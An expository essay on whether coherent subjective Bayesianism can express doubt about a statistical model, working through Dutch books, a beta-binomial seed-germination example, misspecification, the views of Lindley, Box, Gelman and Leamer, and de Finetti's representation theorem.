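# Model misspecification and the claim that coherent subjective Bayesianism excludes model uncertainty

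## Degrees of belief, coherence and statistical models

Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to the possible values of every uncertain quantity and use Bayes' theorem to update them when new data arrive. Subjective Bayesians interpret each probability as one person's degree of belief. Before seeing any data, a subjective Bayesian states how probable each value of an unknown quantity is, and how probable each possible data set would be if that value were the right one. Once the data are observed, the updated probabilities can be calculated from these.

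Statisticians usually choose their models of how data arise from a small number of mathematical families, and few think that any of these families is exactly right. A model is misspecified when none of the distributions it includes matches the process that produced the data. Critics of subjective Bayesianism argue that its adherents cannot express doubt about the model, because their calculations start by assuming that it is correct. The dispute is old and unresolved. French (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, draws on over fifty years of Bayesian practice and accepts that subjective probabilities cannot model all the uncertainties that sound science has to address.

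Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, treated belief as a willingness to bet in "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently at almost the same time, developed it in a long paper of 1937 and returned to it in his *Theory of Probability*, published in English in 1974 and 1975. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from axioms about rational choice. Dennis Lindley, who headed the statistics department at University College London until 1977, defended the subjective position in print into the 2000s and conceded less than most of its defenders. George Box, a British-born statistician at the University of Wisconsin, used Bayesian methods himself but argued, chiefly in papers from 1976 to 1982,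 that science needs more than Bayesian methods. The American economist Edward Leamer approached the problem through the analysis of economic data in *Specification Searches* (1978) and in articles of the early 1980s.

### Belief as a betting price

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the home team wins a football match and nothing otherwise. If a person considers 40 cents a fair price, and would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at that price, their degree of belief in a home win is 0.4. Bookmakers express the same thing as odds. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) converts odds of o to 1 against an event to a probability of 1/(1 + o), so odds of 4 to 1 against correspond to a probability of 0.2.

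Any single price between zero and a dollar will do, but a person who names several prices can be exposed to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone prices a home win at 40 cents, a draw at 30 cents, and a ticket on "home win or draw" at 60 cents. An opponent who knows nothing about football can sell this person the first two tickets for 70 cents and buy the third for 60. The person then loses 10 cents whatever the result.

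| Result | Ticket on home win | Ticket on draw | Ticket sold on either | Balance of prices | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +$1.00 | 0 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Draw | 0 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Away win | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The person considered each bet fair, but the prices are inconsistent with each other, because a ticket on either of two mutually exclusive results is worth exactly as much as the two separate tickets together, here 70 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that if a set of prices breaks the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no set of bets guarantees a loss, provided the bets are suitably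 restricted (to a finite number, for example).

Degrees of belief are coherent, in de Finetti's term, if they obey the rules of probability, so that no set of bets at the corresponding prices is certain to lose money. Under these rules, every probability lies between 0 and 1, and a certainty has probability 1. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B.

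Philosophers disagree about how much the betting argument proves. A person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever opponent, and an opponent could just as well reverse every bet and give them a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti, however, both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which would be a defect even if no money changed hands. There are also arguments for coherence that don't involve betting. De Finetti imagined a forecaster who receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between the number stated and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who states 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain receives a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while stating 0.5 for each would have reduced the penalty to 0.50 in both cases. Ramsey and Savage derived the probability rules from axioms about decisions.

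Coherence puts very little restriction on what a person believes. One spectator can give the home side a 0.4 probability of winning and another 0.9, and both can be coherent. Coherence restricts how a person's beliefs fit together, including beliefs about what an experiment would teach. In an example from Lindley, B is a hypothesis and A is a possible result of an experiment. Someone judges that A has probability 0.7 if B is true and 0.4 if B is false, and that B would have probability 0.5 if A occurred. Coherence then requires the probability of B to be 0.36 before the experiment and 0.22 if A does not occur. If the person gives 0.3 for the last of these, the four stated probabilities are incoherent and at least one must change.

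The equation that connects them is Bayes' theorem, which follows from writing the probability of "A and B" in two ways with the multiplication rule:

p(B|A) = p(A|B) p(B) / p(A).

Strictly, coherence in this sense governs the beliefs that a person holds at one time. Conditionalization is a further rule, that a person who learns A should adopt p(B|A) as their new degree of belief in B, and philosophers offer separate arguments for it.

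### Ten trials with an unknown success rate

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) contains a small example that uses all the standard terms. A person is about to run ten trials, each of which will succeed or fail, and does not know the success rate θ (theta). The trials could be ten seeds, with germination counting as success.

The prior distribution, p(θ), describes what the person believes about θ before the trials. Box chose a beta distribution, a convenient family for quantities between 0 and 1. His prior, Beta(4,16), has a mean of 0.2 and a density proportional to θ³(1 − θ)¹⁵. Someone with this prior would give odds of about three to one that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a probability of only 0.002 that it exceeds 0.5.

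A prior alone has no consequences for data. For that the person needs a sampling model, the family of distributions p(y|θ) that gives the probability of each data set for each parameter value. If y is the number of successes in ten trials, the natural family is the binomial:

p(y|θ) = C(10, y) θ^y (1 − θ)^(10 − y),

where C(10, y) counts the ways of choosing which y of the ten trials succeed. There is one member of the family for each value of θ. All of them share two assumptions: every trial has the same success rate and, for a given θ, the result of one trial has no bearing on the next.

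The parameter θ is never observed. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, describes it as a construct that is not part of the original practical problem of predicting future observations from existing ones. People introduce θ because it makes the probabilities far easier to specify, and de Finetti justified this step for observations whose order a person judges irrelevant.

Box defines the model as the sampling model and the prior together, the joint distribution p(y,θ) = p(y|θ)p(θ), arguing that only the two together state in full what the person tentatively believes. Lindley uses the word in the same sense and points out that most statisticians apply it to the sampling model alone. In Box's sense, a doubt about the model can be a doubt about the sampling model or the prior.

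With both parts in hand the person can work out, before planting anything, how probable each possible outcome is. This is the predictive distribution,

p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ,

an average of the binomial probabilities over all values of θ, with the prior as weights. The table compares it with the probabilities for someone who is certain that θ is 0.2.

| Successes in ten trials | Prior Beta(4,16) | θ certain to be 0.2 |
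|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.163 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.201 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| 6 or more | 0.022 | 0.006 |

Both columns have a mean of two successes. The first is more spread out because it includes both chance variation in the trials and uncertainty about the success rate.

Now suppose that three of the ten trials succeed. The person substitutes y = 3 into the sampling model to get the likelihood, a function of θ equal to 120 θ³(1 − θ)⁷. Its value is 0.057 at θ = 0.1, 0.201 at 0.2, 0.267 at 0.3 and 0.117 at 0.5. It peaks at 0.3, the observed proportion of successes. Each value is the probability of the data given a rate, not the probability of that rate, so the values need not add up to 1.

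To get probabilities for the rates, the person applies Bayes' theorem:

p(θ|y) = p(y|θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The denominator is the predictive probability of the three observed successes, 0.170. It does not depend on θ, so it only rescales the result. The numerator is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷ × θ³(1 − θ)¹⁵ = θ⁶(1 − θ)²², which is the form of a Beta(7,23) distribution. This posterior distribution describes the person's beliefs about θ after seeing the data. Its parameters are the prior's 4 plus the three observed successes and the prior's 16 plus the seven observed failures.

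The posterior mean is 7/30, or 0.233, which is also the probability the person should now give to success on an eleventh trial. It lies between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed 0.3, but nearer to the prior mean because the prior is equivalent to twenty trials and the data are only ten. The prior density was 2.2 times as high at 0.2 as at 0.3, and the likelihood is 1.33 times as high at 0.3 as at 0.2, so the posterior density is still 1.66 times as high at 0.2. The standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the person is about θ, has fallen from 0.087 to 0.076.

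### Doubt within a model and doubt about it

That figure of 0.076 measures uncertainty about θ for someone who accepts that there is a single θ. French accordingly describes the posterior as what a scientist knows about a quantity "within model".

Suppose the merchant filled the order from two packets, so that five of the seeds are dead and each of the other five germinates with probability 0.6. On average three of the ten will germinate, as they would with a common rate of 0.3. But this process can never produce more than five successes, whereas the binomial distribution with θ = 0.3 gives six or more a probability of 0.047. No other value of θ matches the process either, because any rate strictly between 0 and 1 allows six successes, a rate of 0 allows none, and a rate of 1 makes all ten certain. The sampling model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no member of it matches the process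 that produced the data. If three seeds germinate, Bayes' theorem still gives Beta(7,23), because the formula uses only the count.

Some subjective Bayesians dislike talk of a model matching the world. Lindley calls it unsound to refer to the true model because he thinks a model describes a relation between a person and the world. One can describe the seeds without the phrase "the true model" by saying that anyone who planted many such batches would find frequencies that no binomial distribution reproduces.

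A badly placed prior is a separate fault from misspecification. If the ten seeds did share a germination rate of 0.7, the binomial family would contain the right description, so the model would not be misspecified, even though the person had thought a rate above one half almost impossible.

Model uncertainty is doubt about which model to use, or about whether any model under consideration is adequate, rather than doubt about θ within a model. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, observes that one could write down infinitely many models for any realistic problem, so the most important uncertainty is often about which ones to consider. A gardener who has heard that the merchant sometimes mixes packets can write down a two-packet model and compare its fit with that of the binomial model. Another gardener may only suspect that something is wrong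 with the seeds, without being able to say what, and so is also uncertain about the model but has no second one to write down.

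## The argument that coherence leaves no room for doubt about the model

The gardener who suspects that something is wrong with the seeds, but cannot say what, has a doubt that no probability for θ expresses. Critics of subjective Bayesianism argue that a coherent person has nowhere to put such a doubt. In steps, their argument is:

1. A person should express all of their uncertainty as probability.
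2. The person's prior and sampling model express all the uncertainty they have about the problem.
3. The person's probabilities change only by conditioning on data.
4. Therefore nothing the person observes can count as finding the model wrong.

Even when the data look strange, conditioning can only move probability from some values of θ to others. To doubt the whole model, a person would have to move probability to something outside it, but there is nothing outside it if their prior and sampling model already express all their uncertainty. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, call a view of this kind "the usual story" and reject it. By their account, its adherents consider anything not contained in the posterior irrelevant, and any attempt to falsify a model irrational unless it shows up there. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble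 Bayesian*, disagree with them about Bayesian confirmation theory, which treats evidence as whatever raises the probability of a hypothesis, but accept their criticism of the usual story.

Lindley defends without qualification the premise that all uncertainty should be expressed as probability. He rejects even the modest alternative of giving an event a lower and an upper probability, because he has never needed the complication. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician who commented on Lindley's paper when it appeared, thought that many uncertainties should be handled by discussion and further investigation instead of being given a number. His example was the first large British study of smoking and lung cancer, whose investigators dealt with possible biases one at a time, by argument. If Armitage is right, the gardener's suspicion need not be a probability, and the critics' argument fails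 at its first premise. Most of the dispute, however, is about the other two premises.

The argument also mixes three claims. The first is the formal claim that the posterior is conditional on the model and that the outcomes the model allows have a total probability of 1. The second is about attitude, that a model that represents my beliefs cannot be mistaken. The third is about practice, that analysts choose a model for convenience and then treat it as everything they believe.

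### What the calculation takes as given

Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, make the formal claim visible by writing the assumed model, M, into Bayes' theorem:

p(θ|y, M) ∝ p(θ|M) p(y|θ, M).

Every term is conditional on M, so no data set can make M less probable. Suppose a gardener considers only two germination rates, 0.2 and 0.3, and thinks them equally likely. Eight of ten seeds then germinate. The probability of this is 0.00007 if the rate is 0.2 and 0.0014 if it is 0.3. The result is very improbable under both rates, but it is about twenty times more probable under 0.3, so the posterior probability of 0.3 is 0.95. The two posterior probabilities add up to 1, as they would after any other result.

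Nobody disputes this, and it requires none of the three premises. Lindley himself insists that every probability depends on the conditions under which a person states it. But this point doesn't establish the conclusion. The gardener can look at eight seedlings, put the calculation aside and wonder why they considered only 0.2 and 0.3. Only the premise that probabilities change solely by conditioning rules this out. Coherence doesn't imply that premise, because it governs beliefs held at one time.

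### Commitment to a plan

*Planning, Criticism, and Revision* (Leamer, 1989) describes what accepting that premise would mean. Anyone who adopts the Beta(4,16) prior and the binomial sampling model for ten seeds has already planned a response to every possible result. After y successes, their probability that an eleventh seed will germinate must be (4 + y)/30, which is 0.133 if no seeds germinate and 0.467 if all ten do. Someone who sees all ten germinate and gives the next seed at least an even chance has abandoned the plan.

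Leamer writes that classical and Bayesian inference both "require complete commitment to the initial plans" and leave no room for criticism or revision. To calculate how often a procedure would go wrong in repeated samples, a classical statistician has to know in advance what they would do with each sample. Leamer's specific complaint about the Bayesian theory is that it allows for changes of mind only through data, whereas people also change their minds by reasoning, through a flash of insight or in conversation. A gardener might stop believing the binomial model after realising, without observing anything new, that seeds in one tray share their warmth and water and so tend to fail together.

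In their own research on American voters, Gelman and Shalizi first used a model in which higher income raised the chance of voting Republican by the same amount in every state (on the logistic scale). Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. Gelman and Shalizi then let the effect of income vary by state, and found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Conditioning within the first model could never have revealed this, because that model had a single national income effect. Kruschke, a psychologist at Indiana University, agrees that comparing data with a model's predictions frees analysts from the models they first assumed, and notes that Gelman and Shalizi consider this step non-Bayesian.

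Lindley sometimes writes as though he accepted complete commitment. Paraphrasing de Finetti, and admitting some exaggeration, he advises people to think while they construct a model and then leave everything to the computer. He also says that people can reject a model only in favour of a better one. He argues that probability is comparative, and that a person who refuses to vote because every candidate is poor has missed the point of an election. On this view, the gardener with a vague suspicion should keep the binomial model until they think of something better.

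But Lindley does allow people to think of a better hypothesis. David Sprott, another commentator, objected that a hypothesis nobody has thought of has a prior probability of zero, so Bayes' theorem will keep it at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley replied that a person who has considered hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ has stated probabilities only conditional on one of them being right. If another hypothesis occurs to them, they add it to the list and the condition changes.

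For example, suppose the gardener with two rates adds a third, 0.7, at which eight successes have a probability of 0.233. The rate 0.3 is still about twenty times as probable as 0.2. But the gardener also has to decide how probable 0.7 was before the seeds germinated, which the old model doesn't specify.

| Prior probability given to the new rate, 0.7 | Posterior probability of 0.7 after eight successes in ten |
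|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 |

Lindley advises people to ask what they would have thought of the new possibility if they had not seen the data. Someone who notices long runs in a sequence of zeros and ones can look for reasons why each result might depend on the one before, and if they find any, they can put a probability on dependence. If the ones had appeared only at prime-numbered positions, they would find no reason for the pattern and should accept that something extraordinary had happened. This advice is sensible, and it keeps a person coherent before and after the revision. But it gives up the premise that beliefs change only by conditioning, because the person has added a possibility, and Bayes' theorem can only redistribute probability among the possibilities already in the set.

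### Whether a stated belief can be mistaken

Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, remembers talking to poster presenters at a 1991 conference on Bayesian statistics in Valencia. They told him that they had no interest in checking whether their models fitted the data, and that such checks were illegitimate because a Bayesian model expressed a subjective prior and so could not be tested. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting this attitude more than once. The attitude depends on a strong reading of the premise that the prior and sampling model express all of a person's uncertainty. On this reading, whatever the person has written down is exactly what they believe, so nobody else can correct it.

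Yao and Gelman call this a "solipsistic doctrine". They argue that if people could in general write down precisely what they believe, nobody would need Bayes' theorem, because people could look at the data and write down the posterior directly. People evidently can't do that, so it is hard to see why a distribution they wrote down before seeing the data should be beyond challenge.

Twenty years earlier, Lindley had also asked why someone who can assess a prior directly shouldn't assess the posterior directly too. He answered that people usually have more information about how data arise and, above all, that working through the prior and the sampling model makes their conclusions from different possible data sets consistent with one another. Anthony O'Hagan, also commenting on the paper, added that direct assessments of what future data will show are likely to be very inaccurate, and that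 building them up from simpler judgements gives better results. A gardener may know roughly how often seeds germinate but still be bad at judging, unaided, how far three successes in ten should shift that opinion.

This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it does not make the prior irrefutable, because a person who can misjudge their posterior can also misjudge their prior. When a person has to change one of several incoherent probabilities, as in Lindley's example, the rules of probability allow that one to be the prior. Lindley acknowledges that people tend to be overconfident and state distributions that are too narrow, and he considers research on how to assess probabilities the most important task in statistics. Yao and Gelman accept that coherence is useful for finding such mistakes. If a posterior makes no sense to the person who calculated it, some part of the model must conflict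 with what they know, and they can look for that part.

Lindley's actual claim is narrower. When John Nelder remarked that one can be coherent and wrong, he answered, "You are never wrong on the evidence that you have", provided you express your beliefs coherently. Later evidence may show that you were wrong, but he challenged his critics to say what "wrong" could mean before it arrives. David Cox had suggested one meaning. While helping to write a report on whether mobile telephones damage health, he said he could work out roughly what his own probability was, but he wanted to know what it ought to be, given how often laboratory studies of this kind had misled people about human health. Lindley agreed that a probability should rest on information. But coherence does not ensure that people use their information well, so a coherent model can still be open to criticism on the evidence available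 at the time.

### Convenient models

One objection is that, in practice, few statistical models represent anyone's beliefs. Gelman observes that even leading statisticians build their models "Tinkertoy-style from previously manufactured parts", such as normal and Poisson distributions, and thinks it silly to suppose that these conventional choices represent subjective belief. Gelman and Shalizi say that statisticians choose them partly for mathematical convenience, disciplinary tradition and ease of computation. The mathematician John Kingman told Lindley that he worried even more about the sampling model than about the prior, because so many statisticians take the sampling model for granted. Lindley himself wrote that standard models should never replace careful construction from the practical realities.

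Yao and Gelman use a simple example to show that a conventional model can be far from what its user believes. An experiment produces an estimate of a treatment's effect that is one standard error above zero. Many analysts would combine it with a flat prior, which treats effects of every size as equally plausible. The posterior is then normal and centred on the estimate, with a 0.84 probability that the effect is positive. An analyst who really believed this should accept a bet at odds of about five to one. Yao and Gelman expect that people who regularly made such bets would lose money, because noise alone often produces estimates of this size. They suggest that a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one standard error, would often be more reasonable. It reduces the probability to 0.76, or odds of about three to one. For an estimate two standard errors above zero, the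 probability is 0.98 with the flat prior and 0.92 with the normal prior.

In practice, analysts who use the flat prior don't offer such bets. They report an interval that includes zero and call the evidence weak. They behave like people who have more doubt than their model expresses, so the premise that the prior and sampling model express all their uncertainty is false for them. They also can't use the Valencia presenters' defence that nobody may test a prior that is someone's belief, because they chose theirs as the textbook default.

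### Moving doubt into the prior

A subjective Bayesian can reply that an analyst who doubts the sampling model should express that doubt in the prior. Box illustrates this with the assumption that measurement errors are normally distributed. The normal distribution belongs to wider families that have an extra shape parameter, β, and it is the member with β = β₀. The analyst can adopt one of these families as the sampling model and choose a prior that puts all its probability on β₀. Every result stays the same, but the assumption of normality has moved from the sampling model to the prior. An analyst who is unsure about normality can spread some of the probability over other values of β.

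Box concludes that one cannot separate prior beliefs from assumptions about the structure of the model. Leamer reaches the same conclusion by imagining a list of parameters long enough to describe almost any process. An ordinary sampling model fixes nearly all of them at chosen values, which amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on those values and leaves only the few remaining parameters uncertain. De Finetti considered parameters a device for specifying probabilities of observable events, so he would not have been troubled that the same assumption can be placed in either the prior or the sampling model.

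Lindley's version uses Student's t, a family of bell-shaped distributions with a parameter called the degrees of freedom. Large errors are more common when this parameter is smaller, and the distribution is normal when it is infinite. Suppose a laboratory tests an instrument on an object of known size, so that it can observe each error directly. The errors have a known scale of 1, and one of them is 4.

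| Shape | Density at an error of 4 | Prior if normality is certain | Posterior | Prior with some doubt | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00013 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.305 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.0020 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.463 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.0092 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.232 |

An analyst who is certain that the errors are normal learns nothing about the shape of their distribution from the large error. The analyst who allowed a 10% chance of something else now thinks the errors are probably not normal. This second analyst expressed a doubt about the sampling model as a probability and updated it by conditioning. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that a coherent person cannot doubt an assumption about how the data arise. Such a person can doubt any assumption they can write as one value of a parameter among others.

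The enlarged model is still an assumption. Box says that listing alternative models merely extends the definition of the model, and that the larger model may also be inadequate. Suppose that the laboratory's next twenty errors are all positive. All three distributions in the table are symmetric about zero, and the analyst has assumed that errors are independent, so the probability of twenty positive errors is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, under each of them. Because this probability is the same under all three, the signs cannot shift any probability from one distribution to another. The posterior for the shape will be the same as if ten of the errors had been negative and their sizes unchanged.

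Anyone in the laboratory would notice twenty positive errors in a row and suspect that the instrument reads high. They could then add a parameter for its bias, with its own prior. But this model might assume that the bias is the same every day, and someone would have to notice if it drifted. David Bartholomew commented that Lindley's advice to use ever larger models "looks suspiciously like an infinite regress".

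### A single prior over everything

The regress would stop if a person started with a prior over everything. Lindley describes the ideal Bayesian as someone with one model that embraces the whole world, and he quotes Savage's advice that a model should be as big as an elephant. Such a person's prior and sampling model would express all their uncertainty. The critics' conclusion would still hold, but it would be harmless, because the data could not reveal a possibility the person had left out.

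Lindley calls this ideal impractical. He tells analysts to use the largest model their computers can handle and to think of it as part of a larger one, just as a normal model is a special case of the t model, with infinite degrees of freedom. He admits that working with a small model often causes distortion.

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, an online essay by a statistician who once believed in the ideal, examines what it would require. An analyst would have to behave roughly as if they had the prior, though they wouldn't have to write it out. For example, they would use a linear model for some economic data because everything they knew about the world made it probable that a linear model would describe those data well. Their conclusions about one problem would also have to agree with their conclusions about every related problem. The writer found no convincing example of anyone who had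 put even a small part of their beliefs into a prior in this way.

One of the essay's examples concerns patients. If 80 out of 100 randomly chosen patients survive a treatment, most people would conclude that the survival rate in the population is around 0.8. A statistician with a small model can give this rate a uniform prior and reach much the same answer. Someone with a prior over everything cannot treat the rate as a separate quantity, because it depends on how each kind of patient responds. In a simplified version of the example, there are 10,000 equally common kinds of patient, and the prior makes their survival probabilities independent of each other and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. That sounds open-minded. But if the hundred patients are all of different kinds, each survivor raises the expected survival probability for their own kind from 1/2 to 2/3, each death lowers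 it to 1/3, and the other 9,900 kinds stay at 1/2. The expected survival rate in the population is then

(80 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3 + 9,900 × 1/2) / 10,000 = 0.501.

The person who chose this prior was unintentionally almost certain that the overall rate was close to one half, since the standard deviation of that rate under the prior is only 0.003. They can repair the prior by giving the overall rate a uniform distribution and then letting the kinds of patient vary around it. But the next question may be about survival among patients who share some complicated combination of genes, and the repaired prior may imply an equally unintended belief about them. A prior over everything would have to assign reasonable probabilities for all such questions at once, including those that nobody has asked yet.

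It would also have to include theories that nobody has thought of. Nelder argued that probabilities require a bounded set of possibilities, whereas in science someone may at any time propose a theory outside the current set. Bartholomew asked how anybody could choose their first prior, before they had any background knowledge. Lindley answered that he did not know how people get started, but that it makes no difference in practice, because anyone who faces a real problem already knows something about the quantities in it. That knowledge is enough to build a small model, but nobody has the ideal Bayesian's prior, so nobody can judge what the model has left out by comparing the two.

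## De Finetti on what a model is and where it idealises

De Finetti regarded a statistical model as a way of organising a person's opinions about things they could observe, and he thought it made no sense to ask whether the model was true. He would therefore have agreed with the critics that no observation can show a coherent opinion to be false. But he also wrote, over more than forty years, about how the coherent person of his theory differs from a real one, and some of what he wrote applies directly to doubt about a model.

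### Probabilities for things people can observe

In de Finetti's theory, people have probabilities only for events whose outcomes they could observe. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, trace this to his use of bets, since nobody can settle a bet on an event without an observable outcome. A gardener can bet that the next seed will germinate, or that between 200 and 300 of the next thousand will, but nobody could settle a bet that θ, the germination probability in a binomial model, lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The gardener's distribution for θ is useful because it leads to probabilities for how many seeds will germinate. Some statisticians have since revived this idea by modelling predictions directly. De Finetti used "prior" for every probability that rests on information external to the data, so he would have counted the binomial sampling model as part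 of the gardener's prior opinion.

He took the same view of scientific laws. In his 1931 essay *Probabilism* (p. 171 of the English translation), he argued that natural laws keep all their value for forecasting as "laws of thought". In his view, someone who calls them true says something meaningless but forecasts just as well. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, calls this outlook a strong form of pragmatism that de Finetti held all his life. According to Sumpter's summary of the 1937 lectures, de Finetti argued that coherent beliefs already reproduce observed frequencies, which leaves nothing for an objective probability to explain. In the preface to *Theory of Probability*, he classed objective probability with fairies and witches.

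D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, defends this position with an example. Six identical-looking boxes each hold five balls. One has no white balls, one has one, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability that the next ball from that box is white is now 0.73, and hardly anyone disputes the figure. Yet if they went on drawing from the box for years, the proportion of white balls would settle near 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and never near 0.73. The figure describes what the person knows, not a property of any box. In this case anyone can check the parameter, the proportion of white balls, by opening the box, but a gardener has no such way to check.

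Sumpter thinks that de Finetti's talk of fairies concedes too much, because it suggests that de Finetti looked for objective probability in the world and failed to find it. Sumpter asks instead what a person could compare their degree of belief with. The outcome of a single shot at goal is either 0 or 1. If they use the scoring rate of similar shots, somebody has to decide which shots are similar, so they are comparing one model with another. This argument supports de Finetti's practical conclusion better than his own rhetoric does. The "true" germination rate of a seed similarly depends on whether the gardener groups it with its packet, its variety or its tray.

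A model can still be misspecified on de Finetti's view. When the merchant has mixed two packets, a follower of de Finetti will say that the gardener's opinions about seeds are at fault, not that the gardener has made a false statement about θ.

### The representation theorem

De Finetti still had to explain why people who care only about observable events should write down a θ. He started from exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the observations makes no difference to their joint probability. A gardener who judges three seeds exchangeable gives "success, failure, failure" the same probability as "failure, failure, success".

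This is weaker than judging the seeds independent. Someone who thought them independent would learn nothing about the eleventh seed from the first ten. The gardener with the Beta(4,16) prior raises the probability that the eleventh seed succeeds from 0.2 to 0.233 after three successes in ten, whichever three they were.

Suppose that a person judges a sequence of 0s and 1s exchangeable, and would do so however long the sequence became. De Finetti proved that their probabilities must then have the form

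P(k successes in a given order in n trials) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The left-hand side is an opinion about observable results. On the right, θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k) is the probability of that order for someone who is certain that the success rate is θ and treats the trials as independent. The integral averages this probability over the possible rates, weighted by F. F is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 that describes what whoever holds the opinion on the left believes about the proportion of successes in a very long run. For the gardener, F is Beta(4,16), which gives each of the 120 possible orders of three successes in ten a probability of 0.0014, or 0.170 in total.

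In the lecture notes *Statistical inference*, Goldstein uses a bucket of counters to explain informally why this works. The bucket holds one counter for each of N trials, where N is very large, and each counter is marked as a success or a failure. If you consider the order of the trials irrelevant, you give success on any particular trial the same probability as drawing a success counter at random from the bucket. If you knew that M of the N counters were successes, you would treat a few draws as nearly independent, each with probability M/N of success. You don't know M/N, so you average over your opinion about it. As N grows, M/N becomes θ and your opinion about it becomes F. The prior and the binomial sampling model therefore both follow from the single judgement that the order of the observable results is irrelevant.

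Suppose the gardener knows that five of the ten seeds are dead but can't tell which. The gardener judges the results exchangeable but gives more than five successes a probability of zero. No useful choice of F can match this, because every rate above zero gives more than five successes a positive probability. The theorem's condition about length is not met, because these ten seeds are not the start of an unlimited sequence that the gardener would judge exchangeable. A gardener who used the binomial family here could be right that the order of the seeds is irrelevant and still have the wrong sampling model.

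### From yes-or-no results to measurements

A success rate is a single number, so for 0s and 1s the theorem leaves only F to choose. Edwin Hewitt and Savage extended the result to observations of any kind, and far more is then left open. In Goldstein's statement, a person who judges an unlimited sequence of measurements Y₁, Y₂, … exchangeable must have probabilities of the form

P(Y₁ in A₁, …, Yₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ Q(A₁) … Q(Aₙ) dF(Q).

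Here A₁ to Aₙ are sets of possible values, such as "between 2 and 3", and Q is a probability distribution for one measurement. F is now an opinion about which distribution a very long run of measurements would display. The possibilities include every distribution, even skewed ones, ones with several peaks and ones without a formula. Someone who adopts the normal family has put all of F on normal distributions, and exchangeability gives them no reason to do so. Box remarked that one can move normality from the sampling model into the prior, and for exchangeable observations the general theorem implies this.

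One can state the extra judgement in de Finetti's own terms, as an opinion about observables. Suppose a laboratory can observe an instrument's errors, and someone considers any two lists of errors of the same length equally probable if their squares have the same sum. If they hold this for lists of every length, then by a further theorem their opinion must be a mixture of normal distributions centred on zero. For instance, they must think errors of 3 and 4 exactly as probable as errors of 5 and 0, because both pairs have squares that add up to 25. Under Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the second pair is about seven times as probable as the first. An analyst who has seen an instrument occasionally produce a large error may well find the second pair more believable. If so, their opinion is not such a mixture, whatever family they use in the analysis.

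### Where de Finetti said the theory idealises

De Finetti's remarks about idealisation concern several things, and they support some of the warnings one might draw from them much better than others.

Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, report the pages on exact probabilities from the Italian original of de Finetti's 1931 essay. On page 40 he admits that people's opinions often determine a probability only very roughly. On page 41 he says that he replaces his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who has no trouble grading beliefs, much as a physicist replaces sensations with exactly measurable quantities. Two pages later he adds that a feeling is much harder to measure than a length. He still thought it better to calculate with exact numbers. If a doctor will come with a probability between 0.80 and 0.95 and, having come, will cure the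 patient with a probability between 0.25 and 0.40, the probability of both can be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.38. De Finetti considered this range little better than saying that a visit and a cure together are somewhat more doubtful than a cure once the doctor has come. In a note to the 1964 translation of his 1937 lectures (page 111), he wrote that his subject was coherent behaviour, and that it did not matter that real people are only more or less coherent.

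De Finetti thought that talk of a true parameter θ is meaningless except as shorthand for opinions about observations. This goes further than admitting that some numbers are rough, because a rough number can be refined, but no amount of care will make it possible to settle a bet on the value of θ.

The texts give less support to the idea that de Finetti warned against mistaking mathematical convenience for substance. Gelman and Hennig recall that he accused frequentists of "adhockeries for mathematical convenience". He also spent much of his career arguing against countable additivity, the rule that lets mathematicians add up infinitely many probabilities. Someone who thinks every positive whole number is equally likely to come up in a lottery breaks this rule, since each number would need a probability of zero and the zeros would have to add up to 1. De Finetti would not exclude such an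 opinion just to simplify the mathematics. But both complaints were about other people's theories, and neither amounts to a warning to subjective Bayesians that their own normal or binomial family may be a convenience. Gelman and Hennig make that point themselves when they observe that ease of computation often influences subjective priors as well.

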